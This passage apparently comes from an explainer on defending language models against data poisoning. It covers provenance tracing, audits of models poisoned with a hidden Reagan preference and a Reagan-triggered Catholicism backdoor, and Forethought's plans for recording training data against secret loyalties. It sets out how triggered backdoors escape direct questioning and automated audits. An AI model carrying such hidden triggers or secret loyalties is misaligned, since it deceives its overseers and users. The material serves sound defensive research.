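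Phantom Transfer leaves no trigger phrase to search for, so the operator would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one provenance group each time. This is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining. The attack needs a large share of the data, so leaving out the poisoned group should clearly weaken the effect, unless the attacker used several groups.

Tracing starts only once somebody notices the harm. A backdoor with a secret password may do nothing until the attacker uses it.

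### Questioning the trained model

An audit looks for misbehaviour in the finished model before release. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage is smaller if the defender doesn't know what to look for.

Draganov and colleagues tested several audits on models poisoned with a hidden preference for Reagan. In the simplest, they asked the model directly about its preferences, and a second language model judged whether anything was wrong. This audit flagged the poisoned models in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

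They also built a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean. Direct questions worked much less well on this version because an auditor who never mentions Reagan sees little of the behaviour.

### Recording all training data

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers how far this defence depends on a complete record of the training data. The author, who calls it a rough research note, worries about future AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person or group. The note describes three levels of security. In Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything a model learns from, audits the trained model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B is the same without the record. Plan C has only the audits, and the author suspects that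 leading AI companies are currently at this level.

In the proposed experiments, one team plants poison and another tries to find it. If the defenders lose, the organisers give them more resources, such as the full record, until they win reliably. This would show whether the record is necessary or whether better audits could replace it. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually, but would still give it about 55% of the research effort, compared with 40% for Plan A. This is because companies are more likely to rely on Plan B if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

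Nobody has settled the question, but Phantom Transfer shows that a complete record isn't enough by itself. The filters had access to every training item, and some had a full description of the attack. The record would have to be useful for tracing poison and helping auditors decide what to ask. Forethought suggests, for example, treating data created during training with extra caution, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor harmless-looking items to it.

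The main reason to keep records now is that operators can't create them later. A company that discards its training data and then finds a backdoor can't search that data for the trigger or tell which of its other models were trained on the same 250 documents.
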